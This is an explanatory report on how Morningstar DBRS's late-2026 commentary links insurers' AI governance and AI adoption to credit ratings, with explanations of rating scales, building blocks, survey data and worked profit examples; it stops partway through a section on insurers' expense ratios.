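# Morningstar DBRS on AI governance as a credit issue for insurers

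## What does an insurer's credit rating measure?

The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS now treats AI governance as the central credit issue for insurers and the reinsurers that insure them, Bolivar reported on 1 December in *AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (2026). AI governance is the rules and checks around a company's use of artificial intelligence. According to the headline, insurers that adopt AI more slowly than their competitors face higher costs and slower claims.

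A credit issue is anything that affects whether a company will pay what it owes, which for an insurer is mostly claims.

### How an insurer makes and loses money

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. In the meantime it invests the money, largely in bonds, and keeps the income. Besides claims, premiums have to cover operating costs such as salaries, computer systems, and commissions to brokers and agents.

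Analysts judge the insurance side of the business, which they call underwriting, by three ratios. The loss ratio is claims and the cost of settling them, divided by premiums. The expense ratio is the cost of selling policies and running the business, divided by premiums. The combined ratio is the sum of the two. For example, a car insurer might collect €100 million in premiums, spend €68 million on claims and their settlement, and spend €27 million on everything else. Its loss ratio is then 68%, its expense ratio 27% and its combined ratio 95%, which leaves an underwriting profit of €5 million. If an icy winter adds €8 million of claims, the combined ratio rises to 103% and the insurer loses €3 million on underwriting. Claims handlers' wages count as a cost of settling claims, so if AI reduces them, the loss ratio falls and the expense ratio stays the same.

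Morningstar DBRS's *Siat Societa Italiana di Assicurazioni e Riassicurazioni p.A* (2024), a full rating report on a marine insurer in Genoa, shows the combined ratio falling from 102.2% in 2019 to 86.8% in 2023. Siat lost money on underwriting in 2019 but still made a net profit of €89,000 because it had other income. The two component ratios moved in opposite directions over the period. Between 2021 and 2022, the loss ratio rose from 65.7% to 82.0% while the expense ratio fell from 23.6% to 8.0%, so the combined ratio barely changed. Such closely matched shifts look more like a change in accounting or in Siat's reinsurance terms than a sudden gain in efficiency. An analyst would therefore need to check the loss ratio before attributing a lower expense ratio to new technology.

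Siat also shows why reinsurers exist. A single shipwreck can lead to a very large claim for a company of its size, so it passes around 70% of its premiums to reinsurers, which in return bear a large part of its losses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused insured losses of $60 billion in today's money, and reinsurers absorbed roughly two-thirds of that, according to Morningstar DBRS's *Terrorism Insurance 25 Years After September 11*. The attacks led to claims on many kinds of policy at once, though insurers had treated those risks as separate.

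### Who reads ratings, and which ones

An insurer that buys reinsurance still owes its policyholders the whole claim if the reinsurer fails. This is why buyers of reinsurance care about reinsurers' ratings, and why Morningstar DBRS counts it in Siat's favour that its reinsurers are highly rated.

Other readers have much the same worry. A policyholder pays today for a promise that may fall due in twenty years, and has no practical way to inspect the insurer's books. A broker does not want to recommend a company that later cannot pay. A bank that lends against a building needs the insurer to be solvent if the building burns. Lenders also want to be repaid by insurers and their parent companies, which borrow by selling bonds.

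Claims and bonds are different debts, and agencies rate them separately. Morningstar DBRS's *Product Guide* (2024) defines a financial strength rating as the agency's assessment of an insurer's ability to pay policyholders' claims and benefits in full and on time. It defines an issuer rating as the agency's assessment of how likely a company is to default, which serves as the reference point for rating that company's bonds. "On time" means when payment is due. An insurer that takes six weeks to settle a claim that a competitor settles in two may irritate its customers without being closer to default, so slow claims handling can affect a financial strength rating only indirectly, for instance through lost customers.

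The financial strength rating comes first in the analysis. Patrick Douville, a vice president at the agency, explained in the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *An inside view on Credit Rating Agencies* that policyholders rank ahead of other creditors and that the rest of the rating structure follows from this. Investors who lend to a holding company, which owns an insurer but sells no insurance itself, rank lower. Under the methodology that DBRS (2015) introduced, the holding company is typically rated two notches below its insurer. The Canadian group Definity had this gap in June 2024. Morningstar DBRS's *Definity Financial Corporation* (2024) lists a financial strength rating of A for the insurance company and an issuer rating of BBB (high), two notches lower, for the parent.

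The financial strength scale runs from AAA, for exceptional strength, down to C, and the agency's descriptions turn to "weak" at BB. Most categories have a (high) and a (low) step. A separate grade, R, marks an insurer that a regulator has taken under supervision. The *Product Guide* describes ratings as opinions about relative risk, so an A insurer should be safer than a BBB insurer, but neither grade predicts a particular probability of default. Agencies can also differ about the same company. Power Corporation's *Credit ratings* investor page shows the Canadian financial group's senior debt rated A+ by Standard & Poor's and A, one notch lower, by DBRS.

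Alongside a rating, agencies publish an outlook, which indicates which way the rating might move. Morningstar DBRS calls this a trend and marks it Positive, Stable or Negative. A Negative trend is a warning that doesn't change the rating itself, and the agency generally resolves it within twelve months. An agency's view of a whole sector is separate from its outlook for any one company. When DBRS took a neutral view of one insurance market, Reinsurance News noted that the view described the market as a whole and didn't indicate where any single company's rating was heading.

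### The five building blocks

Morningstar DBRS grades an insurer on five "building blocks." All five appear in the decision by Morningstar DBRS (2025) to confirm its ratings of Awbury, a specialty insurer in Bermuda, under the September 2024 version of its insurance methodology. Douville described them in the actuaries' interview.

Franchise strength is how secure an insurer's market position, customer base and reputation are. It also includes the range of its products and sales channels, and how well management runs the company.

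Earnings ability is the capacity to make enough profit to pay for growth and give investors a return.

Risk profile covers the risks an insurer takes, from the policies it sells to the bonds it holds, and how well it controls those risks. It includes operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed systems, faulty procedures or human error.

Liquidity is the ability to raise cash for claims and withdrawals when they fall due. An insurer that has to sell investments in a hurry may do so at a loss.

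Capitalisation is the size of the financial cushion that absorbs losses before they reach policyholders. Siat's capital in 2023 was 168% of what European solvency rules required.

The grades for the two insurers look like this:

| Building block | Siat, July 2024 | Awbury, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise strength | Strong | Moderate |
| Earnings ability | Strong/Good | Strong/Good |
| Risk profile | Good/Moderate | Good |
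| Liquidity | Strong/Good | Strong/Good |
| Capitalisation | Good/Moderate | Strong/Good |
| Financial strength rating | A (high) | A |

Awbury's rating is a notch lower than Siat's, although Awbury has the better grade on two blocks and the worse grade on one. The difference is largely due to support from Siat's parent, the Italian insurer UnipolSai, which the table does not show. The agency expects UnipolSai to support Siat, so it gives both companies the same rating. If UnipolSai's rating fell, Siat's would fall too, however well Siat was run.

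None of the five blocks is reserved for technology. Morningstar DBRS's *Insurance Companies Increasingly Look to AI* (July 2025) places the risks of AI mainly under franchise strength and risk profile.

### Commentary, methodology and rating action

That July 2025 publication and the one behind the December 2026 news are both commentaries, which are an agency's published opinions on a subject. Insurers may learn from a commentary what the analysts are thinking about, but by itself it doesn't change any rating or rating method. Morningstar DBRS separates rating actions from research in its own publications, as in the headings of *Consider Credit Fundamental Ratings Monthly Briefing August 2026* (2026).

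A methodology is the published set of rules the agency uses to determine a rating. Changing it is a formal process. For the 2022 revision of its insurance methodology, DBRS Morningstar (2022) requested comment on 22 July and adopted the final text on 31 August. The effect of such changes on ratings varies widely. DBRS revised its existing insurance ratings after overhauling the methodology in 2015. The September 2024 update clarified a few points, including how analysts should assess market position, and Morningstar DBRS (2024) judged it immaterial and expected no ratings to change.

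A rating action is a committee's formal decision to assign, confirm, raise or lower the rating or outlook of a named company. The announcement usually sets out what would lead the committee to change the rating. For Awbury, a serious operational mistake that damaged the company's reputation would lead Morningstar DBRS to consider a downgrade only if it came with a lasting decline in earnings or capital.

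These distinctions affect how much weight to give the December 2026 news. An agency can call AI governance the central credit issue in a commentary without changing any ratings. The claim would be stronger if AI governance appeared in the agency's methodology, or if a rating committee cited it as a reason for changing an insurer's rating.

### Who Morningstar DBRS is, and who pays it

The agency began in Toronto in 1976 as DBRS, expanded into the United States and Europe in the 2000s, and joined the American investment research company Morningstar in 2019. According to Morningstar DBRS's anniversary profile, *Challenging the status quo since 1976*, it rates more than 4,500 issuers and 68,000 securities and is one of the world's four largest rating agencies. Its strongest market is still Canada, where Insurance Business' *Morningstar DBRS* ranks it first. The agency opened an Asia-Pacific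 hub in Sydney in 2025.

Insurers both receive and use Morningstar DBRS ratings. Since April 2026, insurers in Japan have been able to use the agency's ratings of their investments to calculate how much capital the country's new solvency rules require them to hold.

Most of the money for ratings comes from the companies being rated. The *Product Guide* lists issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters among those who may pay for ratings and other credit opinions. Awbury, for example, asked for its own rating. This creates a conflict of interest, because the customer wants a high grade and could take its business elsewhere. But the arrangement also gives analysts access. Awbury opened its accounts, internal documents and management to them, and an outsider could hardly judge a company's internal controls without similar access. The agency does not audit what it receives, however, and cannot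 verify every item independently. Much of the evidence behind its opinion of an insurer's AI governance therefore probably comes from the insurer.

### What AI governance means

AI governance is the set of rules, roles, tests and records by which a company decides where it may use AI, checks how the AI performs and answers for its results. For example, a motor insurer may use software to estimate repair costs from customers' photographs of damage. The insurer has to decide whether the software may settle a claim by itself, and up to what amount. It also has to compare a sample of the estimates with garages' bills, to catch errors such as repeatedly underestimating repairs to one make of car. It needs a record of which version of the software produced each estimate, so that it can give an explanation to a customer who complains, and a named manager with the authority to switch the software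 off. An insurer that uses no such software may be an AI laggard without being badly governed, while a competitor that uses it in every claims office has weak governance if it has never checked an estimate against a bill.

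## What did Morningstar DBRS say about AI governance?

Two journalists' accounts of the commentary differ. Bolivar, writing in the trade publication Insurance Business on 1 December 2026, mentioned AI laggards in the headline and AI governance in the summary. The next day, Mills (2026) wrote in *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings*, on the website Auton AI News, that weak oversight of AI would raise insurers' expense ratios and weaken their competitive standing.

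Mills also lists slower claims service and a weaker credit rating among the consequences. Mills writes that the agency "put a number on" governance failure, but does not report one. Mills does not attribute the article's figures on AI exclusions in business policies and on biased pricing to Morningstar DBRS. Insurance Business tagged Bolivar's report with the keyword "data centers", so the commentary probably also covered insurers' exposure to AI data centers.

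### "The central credit issue"

Bolivar's summary uses the phrase "the central credit issue" without quotation marks, so the wording may well be the journalist's or an editor's. Mills writes "a central credit issue", which allows for others. Mills later says more specifically that the agency's central credit question is whether insurers' governance and risk management are keeping pace with their use of AI, not whether they have adopted it.

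Mills's claim is much narrower than Bolivar's. Taken literally, Bolivar's wording ranks AI governance above capital, catastrophe losses and everything else that can stop an insurer from paying claims. Mills ranks an insurer's AI governance only above its AI adoption, so an analyst could agree with Mills and still worry far more about catastrophe losses.

The narrower version fits the agency's other work better. A year earlier, the agency published its outlook for Canadian property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars, businesses and liability. *Neutral sector view supported by strong capital amid higher loss variability* (Mixides, 2025) reported that the agency weighed strong capital, firm underwriting and cautious reserves against climate-related exposures, rising claims costs and softening prices for commercial policies. Insurance analysts have long had these concerns, and they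 still applied in 2026. To put AI governance above all of them, the agency would have to believe that an insurer with well-tested software and too little capital is safer than one with ample capital and poorly tested software, and nothing in its five building blocks supports that view.

So the agency probably meant that governance is the main thing to examine in an insurer's use of AI. Bolivar's broader wording could still be the agency's own. If it is, the agency's view has changed a lot, and its methodology should eventually reflect that.

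### Slow adopters or weak governors?

The word "laggard" is ambiguous too. *The AI Advantage* (2025), by the technology services company Wipro, uses it in the ordinary sense of a late adopter, predicting a widening gap between leaders and laggards as some insurers delay their investments. The rating agency KBRA (2025) likewise wrote of insurers "left behind" on AI. But the word is also used in discussions of governance, as in Recamara's (2026) report on S&P Global Ratings, headlined *AI governance will separate winning insurers from laggards*.

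Bolivar's headline suggests the ordinary sense, because one would expect higher costs and slower claims from an insurer whose staff still do by hand what competitors have automated. Mills attributes almost the same consequences to weak oversight.

An insurer would respond to the two warnings in nearly opposite ways. It should use more AI if the danger is moving too slowly, but if the danger is weak oversight, it may need to wait until it has checked the AI it already has.

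The consequences favour the ordinary sense. Poor oversight of AI leads most directly to mispriced policies, wrongly rejected claims, lawsuits and fines. Mispriced policies mainly raise the loss ratio, and lawsuits can damage a reputation, but neither has much to do with how quickly an insurer settles an ordinary claim. A higher expense ratio and slower service fit an insurer with too little automation. The most likely explanation is that the agency warned about both slow adoption and weak governance, and that Mills merged the two warnings.

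Both journalists could be right. An insurer that cannot test its software properly may avoid using it for anything important, or may have employees redo the software's work, and so end up as slow and expensive as a competitor that has none. Weak governance would then be one cause of lagging. That is plausible but needs evidence, and many insurers may be slow for simpler reasons, such as old computer systems or too little money.

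### The commentary of July 2025

The agency had already published a six-page commentary on AI on 15 July 2025, which helps interpret the later one. In *Insurance Companies Increasingly Look to AI for Growth and Profitability*, Dreff, Sethi and Alvarez (2025) described what AI could improve and what could go wrong in each of an insurer's activities.

Much of the expected saving is in routine work. AI can draft policy templates, summarise conversations with customers and pull key facts out of large data sets. It can also help an insurer find likely buyers, which makes each new customer cheaper to win. In claims, it can estimate a repair bill from photographs before anyone inspects the car or house. It can also flag possible fraud for an investigator, which lets the insurer pay legitimate claims sooner. After a natural catastrophe, it can estimate the insurer's likely losses more quickly.

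Dreff and colleagues noted that some insurers had publicly disclosed benefits from AI "with a return on investment of three years or more." This presumably means that the projects took at least three years to pay for themselves. If so, an insurer that invests heavily in AI could have a higher expense ratio than a slower competitor for several years, which complicates any warning that slow adopters face higher costs.

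The analysts considered some uses of AI riskier than others. They regarded using AI to choose marketing leads as generally low-risk. They saw benefits and risks as closely linked in customer service, where a chatbot can help a buyer find a suitable policy but may frustrate someone trying to settle an unusual claim, and can create compliance problems.

Morningstar DBRS called the extensive use of AI in underwriting and pricing "one of the most serious challenges" because those decisions directly affect profit. Its main concern was customers whose characteristics are poorly represented in the model's training data. Suppose a home insurer's model was trained on data with few thatched houses and sets their premiums too low. Many owners of thatched houses will buy from the insurer because it is unusually cheap, and the insurer may discover the mistake only after several fires. If the model sets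 the premiums too high, the insurer loses customers it would have been glad to have.

The analysts found some claims decisions "equally concerning". A model that rejects claims on faulty reasoning could expose the insurer to class actions like those against health insurers in the United States. They also mentioned regulatory fines and the greater cyber risk of holding large amounts of data.

Morningstar DBRS said most companies limit these risks through data governance, testing and human oversight. It was less confident about smaller insurers, which may have less developed risk management, tighter resources and less data. The shortage of data is hard to fix with better rules, since a small insurer may not have enough past claims to test a model on.

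On ratings, Dreff and colleagues concluded that AI could strengthen or damage an insurer's franchise through its effect on customers. AI could also improve profits by making insurers more efficient, but it would generally raise operational risks, including legal and compliance risk. They did not say how poor AI governance would have to be to lower an insurer's grade on a building block, or name any insurer whose rating AI had affected.

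### The survey behind it

The only survey in the July 2025 commentary was Wipro's, which the market research firm Coleman Parkes conducted online in October and November 2024. The 100 respondents worked for North American insurance firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Wipro describes them as top executives and their direct or indirect reports. About 63% worked in property and casualty insurance, 44% in life insurance and annuities, and 19% in reinsurance, so some firms were in more than one business. Dreff and colleagues refer to 100 companies, but Wipro counted people, some of whom could have worked for the same company. The region is also uncertain, because Wipro's press release, *U.S. Insurers to More Than Double AI Investment*, places all the respondents at US companies.

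On average, AI took up 8% of these firms' IT budgets in 2024. Respondents expected the share to reach 13% within one to two years and 20% within three to five, or roughly 2027 to 2029. Reinsurers expected the highest share, at 24%. Dreff and colleagues wrote that insurers "have increased" the share to more than 20%, and Reinsurance News repeated this, but respondents had only forecast an average of 20%.

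Drawing on Wipro's survey, Dreff and colleagues also found it "concerning" that some insurers used AI extensively without data usage policies, and wrote that this was more likely at smaller companies. Wipro actually reported on policies for using AI, which differ slightly from data usage policies and are closer to AI governance. The survey answers were about AI in underwriting, one of the uses that worried the analysts most.

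| Annual revenue | Extensive use, with policy | Extensive use, no policy | Some use, with policy | Some use, no policy | Respondents (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million to $999.9 million | 0% | 6% | 56% | 38% | 16 |
| $1 billion to $4.9 billion | 23% | 8% | 54% | 15% | 39 |
| $5 billion to $49.9 billion | 65% | 8% | 23% | 5% | 40 |
| $50 billion or more | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5 |

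The percentages are Wipro's, and the last column is an estimate based on them. Groups of 16, 39, 40 and 5 people would produce every percentage in the table, as well as Wipro's overall findings that 46% of respondents' firms used AI extensively in underwriting and 21% had no formal policy on its use.

If the estimate is right, only seven of the 100 respondents reported extensive use without a policy. The smallest revenue group had one extensive user, who had no policy. In the next two groups, three of 12 and three of 29 extensive users had no policy, and in the largest group, none of the four did. This matches the pattern Dreff and colleagues described, but a different answer from the one extensive user in the smallest group could have reversed it among the smallest companies.

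A better-supported finding is that smaller firms more often lacked a policy, regardless of how much AI they used. Seven of the 16 respondents in the smallest size group had none, compared with nine of 39 in the next group and five of 40 in the one above that. But even the smallest firms surveyed had revenue of half a billion dollars, so the survey doesn't cover the truly small insurers for which limited staff and data would matter most. A written policy also doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

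Wipro has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI services to insurers, and it recommends that they work with outside suppliers. Its figures on benefits are mostly expectations, with 68% of respondents expecting AI to cut underwriting costs and 50% expecting it to make underwriting faster. Wipro acknowledges that insurers have yet to realise many of the benefits. Among respondents, 71% reported difficulty connecting AI to older computer systems, and 69% were concerned about high upfront costs and uncertain returns. The survey is useful evidence of what insurance executives planned and worried about in late 2024, but it cannot establish that slow adopters had higher costs, because Wipro did not compare their costs with those of fast adopters.

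### What changed by December 2026

AI became more common in the meantime. In October 2026, *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reported Moody's finding that two-thirds of insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations, though most did not consistently track the returns. This figure is not directly comparable with Wipro's 46%, which covered only extensive use in underwriting. But once most insurers use AI, analysts are less able to distinguish between them by whether they use it. That may be why Morningstar DBRS put more weight on governance over time.

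Morningstar DBRS's emphasis seems to have shifted. In 2025 its analysts put growth and profitability in their title and called the risks of AI adoption "an important part" of their credit analysis. By December 2026, according to both journalists, governance had become central. The warning to slow adopters also seems to have become more specific. Dreff and colleagues had written only that companies need to invest in AI to stay competitive, while the later reports mention expense ratios and claims service.

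The argument hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the analysts wanted insurers that invest in AI to have "commensurate" risk management, and in 2026, according to Mills, the agency asked whether governance was keeping pace with use. Both standards depend on what an insurer uses AI for, so one that lets AI set prices and reject claims needs more controls than one that uses it only to sort post. An insurer could therefore do worse by these standards if it gave AI more to do and left its rules unchanged.

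No rating action or change of methodology appears to have accompanied the December commentary. Mills's headline links AI failures to credit ratings, but the agency had already made that link in 2025, when Dreff and colleagues warned that badly managed AI could have "negative credit rating implications".

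## How could AI governance raise or lower an insurer's rating?

Morningstar DBRS has no separate grade for AI governance, so AI can change an insurer's rating only by affecting its grades on the five building blocks or how the rating committee expects those grades to move.

### What analysts can measure

Analysts can calculate some of the evidence for a grade from an insurer's accounts, but must judge the rest. In the Canadian Institute of Actuaries interview, Douville described what goes into each block but gave no weights and no split between numbers and judgement, so the sorting in this table is a rough inference from his descriptions.

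| Building block | Mostly numbers | Mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise strength | Market share, mix of products and sales channels | Brand, competitiveness, quality of management |
| Earnings ability | Profits and combined ratio over several years | Whether the profits will last |
| Risk profile | Investments held, exposure to large losses | Risk policies, monitoring, record of managing risk |
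| Liquidity | Cash and saleable assets against claims and withdrawals | How customers would behave in a crisis |
| Capitalisation | Regulatory capital ratio, financial leverage ratio | Whether the cushion suits the risks |

According to DBRS Morningstar's (2023) methodology update, analysts use several measures of profitability to assess an insurer's earnings ability. They average the financial leverage ratio, which compares the insurer's borrowing with its capital, over four quarters, so one bad quarter changes it only a little.

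AI governance belongs in the right-hand column, mainly under risk profile. No standard ratio shows whether an insurer tests its software properly. Good or bad governance eventually affects the accounts, but its effects are mixed with those of everything else that changes costs and claims.

### How AI reaches each building block

The link between AI and an insurer's rating is easiest to follow through earnings. When software takes over routine work, the insurer's expense ratio or loss ratio falls, so it keeps more of each premium and its earnings ability improves. According to Dreff and colleagues, many insurers had already reported such savings by mid-2025. But once most of the market has similar software, competition tends to pass the savings on to customers through lower premiums, and an insurer may then need AI just to maintain its grade.

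Service affects franchise strength. An insurer that pays claims quickly should keep more of its customers, and brokers should be more willing to recommend it. The customers' reaction is the least certain part, because many choose a policy on price and learn how good the claims service is only when they claim. A decline in market position would probably be slow.

Weak AI governance might also worsen an insurer's trend, or rating outlook, before it lowers the rating itself. DBRS Morningstar lowered its grade for the franchise strength of Trisura, a Canadian specialty insurer, from Good/Moderate to Moderate and left the other four grades unchanged. It confirmed Trisura's ratings but changed the trend from Positive to Stable. By December 2025 the trend was Positive again. Trisura's case wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a small change in one grade may have little effect on a rating.

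Mispricing takes longer to show and can do more damage. Until claims come in, an insurer holds reserves based on its estimate of what it still has to pay. If the same faulty model influences both prices and reserves, the accounts look healthy until someone notices the error. The insurer then has to add to its reserves, which reduces its profit and, if the shortfall is large enough, its capital. A motor insurer may find out within a year, because drivers report damaged cars quickly. An insurer that covers surgeons for malpractice may need five years or more, so it depends much more on testing the model before using it.

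Lawsuits and fines can affect a rating in two ways. Compensation and legal fees reduce earnings when the insurer recognises them. The case also becomes part of the insurer's record, which Douville called a key consideration under risk profile. If a model rejected valid claims for two years, analysts will want to know why nobody noticed and whether the insurer's other models have the same fault. A lower risk profile grade could last much longer than the effect on earnings.

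Governance could also affect an insurer's risk profile grade before anything goes wrong. Douville included policies, processes and monitoring in what analysts examine. A committee could therefore mark down an insurer that lets untested software settle claims, even if the software has worked well so far.

AI is least likely to affect liquidity, because customers would have to lose enough confidence to withdraw their savings, or lenders enough to stop lending. Reinsurance News reported Morningstar DBRS's view that access to stable and varied funding is a defining strength of US insurers, which borrow partly by selling notes to investors. A scandal over AI could make that borrowing more expensive, but only if it were severe.

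Good governance probably does more to protect a rating than to raise it. Morningstar DBRS said it would upgrade Awbury if the insurer became much larger and sold a wider range of products while keeping its capital and profits strong, but did not mention better controls. AI might help an insurer grow, and governance might stop the growth from going wrong, but a rating committee would see the growth in the accounts and could reward it without considering AI governance separately.

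### An illustrative example

A hypothetical insurer collects $1 billion in premiums a year and has $500 million of equity, which is what its owners would have left after it paid everything it owed. Its loss ratio is 68% and its expense ratio is 30%, so it earns $20 million a year on underwriting. A hypothetical rival of the same size has used AI to reduce its expense ratio to 28%, and earns $40 million. The example ignores taxes and investment income.

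The slower insurer is still profitable, but its equity grows by $20 million a year less than its rival's. If both keep their profits, the gap reaches $100 million after five years, though a rating committee has little reason to act in any single year.

The gap becomes more serious if prices fall. Suppose the rival cuts its premiums by 2% and collects $980 million for the same policies. After $680 million of claims and $280 million of expenses, it still earns $20 million. The slower insurer can match the cut and earn nothing, which hurts its earnings ability, or keep its prices and lose customers, which hurts its franchise strength. Slow adoption could therefore lower a rating gradually, because the damage builds up as policies come up for renewal, which gives the insurer time to buy better software or save money in some other way.

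Suppose instead that prices stay the same but the rival has controlled its AI poorly. Its software has underestimated the claims on one kind of policy by $20 million a year for three years, and the rival discovers the whole $60 million shortfall at once. The shortfall equals three years of its cost advantage and 12% of its equity. The $40 million it would have earned on underwriting that year covers two-thirds of the shortfall, so it loses $20 million and its equity falls by 4%. A committee could respond within days of the announcement.

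Morningstar DBRS might still decide not to downgrade. The rival can pay its claims, and a loss would have to be more than eight times as large to use up its equity. A fault that the rival finds and fixes may not cause the lasting decline in earnings or capital that the agency would require before downgrading Awbury.

Lost customers could turn it into a lasting problem. If 10% of the rival's customers leave, its premiums fall to $900 million and its claims to $612 million. Its expenses fall by less, because it still has to pay for its offices and computer systems. If expenses fall by 5%, to $266 million, the rival earns $22 million a year and loses almost all its advantage over the slower insurer.

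The example does not show which insurer is safer. If a $60 million failure has a 5% chance of happening in any year, it costs the faster insurer $3 million a year on average, while slow adoption costs the other insurer $20 million. If such failures happened once every three years, they would use up the entire saving from faster adoption. At the 5% rate, shareholders would probably prefer the faster insurer. Policyholders and bondholders might too, since higher profits add to the capital that protects them. But they never receive more than the insurer owes them, so they gain little from extra capital when the insurer already has plenty, and they can lose a lot if it runs out. They should therefore care more than shareholders about rare failures much larger than $60 million.

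Governance can make failures rarer and, by catching errors early, smaller. If the rival had found its fault after one year, the shortfall would have been $20 million, and that year's profit would have covered it. Checking a sample of claims each quarter could therefore be worth far more than it costs.

### Is AI governance "the central credit issue"?

Other things can easily cost an insurer $60 million. If the slower insurer in the example also has $1,200 million of reserves and $1,500 million of investments, it would lose that much if its reserves were 5% too low, its investments fell by 4%, or its claims were about 9% higher than expected. Insurers were facing changes of that size long before they used AI.

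The agency's outlooks emphasise these older risks. Mixides reported that the agency's December 2025 outlook for Canadian property and casualty insurers called underwriting the most important driver of credit performance and listed catastrophe losses among the main credit risks. Besides the fall in commercial premiums, the agency expected changes to car insurance rules in Ontario and Alberta to reduce premiums there. Mixides's detailed account does not mention AI.

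The same outlook shows that insurers' ratings can hold up after heavy losses. Canadian insurers had their most expensive year on record for catastrophes in 2024. Yet at the end of 2025, more of the Canadian insurers that the agency rated had Positive trends than Stable ones, and the agency expected most companies to have enough capital to absorb a year's catastrophe losses. An AI failure would have to be very large, or do lasting harm to the business, to affect a rating more than those losses do.

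Falling premiums strengthen the warning to slow adopters. Morningstar DBRS's *Commercial Property Insurance Prices Are Softening* (2025) attributed the decline mainly to competition and plentiful reinsurance capital, even though insured losses from natural catastrophes were rising. An insurer with high expenses has less room to cut prices in such a market. But cheaper reinsurance also reduces insurers' costs, and slow adopters can benefit as much as anyone.

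For life insurers, investments matter more. *North American life insurers hold firm despite market turbulence* (Recamara, 2026) reported the agency's analysis of ten large companies in the first quarter of 2026. Their adjusted earnings rose by an average of 10% from the previous quarter, helped by higher investment yields and better underwriting. Their net income was lower than their adjusted earnings because the market value of their investments and hedging contracts changed. They also faced growing scrutiny of their private credit, which is lending outside banks and public bond markets. Operating expenses, which AI might reduce, rose and offset only part of the gains.

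Speaking for himself, Douville named changes in technology, including AI, as one of the big themes of recent years, alongside climate change and catastrophe losses, and the growth of private credit. He did not rank these themes.

The rating agency Fitch tested how AI could affect credit ratings in October 2026. Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026) reports that Fitch sees insurers as insulated, although insurance brokers were among the businesses under more pressure. Fitch's scenarios involved disruption, excessive investment and falling asset values, so they don't measure the danger of an insurer losing control of its own AI.

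A subject can also plausibly affect a building block of a rating without being central to the rating. Morningstar DBRS argued in *Gender Diversity Women Still Under Represented* that a lack of commitment to diversity could damage an insurer's reputation and market position, and so its franchise strength. That may be right, but few analysts would consider diversity as important as reserves or capital.

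AI governance could be called "central" mainly because it affects many other drivers of credit performance. Underwriting may be the most important of these, but if a model chooses customers and sets prices, the quality of underwriting depends on how well the insurer checks the model. The same applies to reserves when software estimates future claims, and to catastrophe losses when software estimates how many insured houses stand in a flood plain. Governance could therefore matter at almost every insurer without being the largest risk at any of them, whereas hurricanes are a huge risk for an insurer of Florida homes and almost none for a dental insurer in Manitoba.

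There is some double counting in this argument. If an insurer sets its prices too low, its combined ratio gets worse whether a model or an actuary made the mistake. Analysts already watch that ratio, so they would catch the consequences of poor AI governance without grading governance separately. Examining it helps mainly because it can give them an earlier warning, particularly for policies whose claims take years to arrive.

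Bolivar's phrase "the central credit issue" is therefore reasonable if it means that AI governance affects most of an insurer's work, but not as a ranking of credit risks. An agency can make such a ranking explicit by giving factors different weights. Fitch Ratings' *Insurance Rating Criteria* treat corporate governance and management as a separate credit factor, and analysts weight factors as having higher, moderate or lower influence.

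### Which insurers have most at stake

A small insurer has less capital to absorb a mistake. A $60 million loss is 12% of $500 million of equity but only 1.2% of $5 billion. But the larger insurer may apply the same faulty model to ten times as many policies, which could offset this advantage. Its main advantage is that it can spread the cost of governance over more premiums. If a competent testing team costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of premiums for an insurer that collects $10 billion, but 2.5% for one that collects $200 million. If AI would save the smaller insurer 2% of its premiums, as in the example, the testing would cost more than the AI saved.

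A small insurer may therefore have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, or to use it only for work that needs little testing. It can also rent a third-party model and share the development cost with the supplier's other customers, but it must then rely partly on the supplier's tests. If a rating committee penalised every small insurer for adopting AI slowly, it might push some into using software they cannot check.

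Property and casualty insurers have the most to gain from faster claims and lower handling costs, because they settle large numbers of small claims. They can also correct many pricing mistakes within a year, when policies come up for renewal. A life insurer may have to honour a price for thirty years, so if its model is wrong about how long a group of customers will live, it can raise prices only for new customers. Dreff and colleagues also noted a use of AI specific to life insurers and annuity providers: virtual assistants that recommend investment-linked policies based on the customer's stated risk tolerance. Bad recommendations could lead to complaints many years later, when markets fall and customers discover that their policies don't suit them.

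Reinsurers deal with other insurers instead of millions of households, so they have less routine work to automate, and slower adoption should cost them less. AI governance at the insurers they cover may be a greater concern. If a reinsurer takes 30% of the premiums and losses on the policies that the rival's software misjudged, it bears $18 million of the $60 million shortfall. It can audit the rival's controls before agreeing to the contract, but it cannot switch off the software. If it reinsures several companies that use the same third-party model, one error could produce losses on all those contracts at once.

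## Do insurers that are slow to adopt AI have higher costs and slower claims?

Some insurers that are slow to adopt AI probably do have higher costs and slower claims, but the public evidence doesn't show this for slow adopters as a group. The evidence on costs is mainly executives' opinions about their own companies. The reason AI should help is clearer for claims, but figures for comparing insurers are harder to find.

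### Why some insurers cost more to run

McKinsey's *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance* reports that the average expense ratio for property and casualty insurers has stayed between 27% and 32% since 2005. Leaders are below 22% and laggards are at 32%, and McKinsey writes that technology has only widened the gap. For an insurer with $1 billion in premiums, a ten-point difference in expense ratio amounts to $100 million a year.

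But McKinsey's laggards are insurers with high costs, whatever technology they use, so they may not be slow to adopt AI. The figures would support Morningstar DBRS's warning only if they also showed that high-cost insurers use less AI than low-cost ones.

How an insurer sells its policies probably explains much of the gap. McKinsey found that established insurers selling through several channels, such as agents, brokers and websites, have cost ratios at least 30% higher than those that sell only directly to customers. Almost all of the difference comes from sales and distribution. If a direct insurer has an expense ratio of 22%, a ratio 30% higher is 28.6%. The sales channel could therefore account for about two-thirds of the gap between McKinsey's leaders and laggards.

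An insurer's size also affects its costs. In *Softer Rates and Bigger Risks Are Reshaping the US P&C Market*, Bellizia, Moore and Nelson (2026) of the consultancy BCG observed that the fixed costs of claims handling, distribution and technology increasingly put smaller insurers at a disadvantage. Costs also depend on the type of business, since an insurer of chemical plants may send an engineer to inspect each one, while a car insurer can price a policy from an online form.

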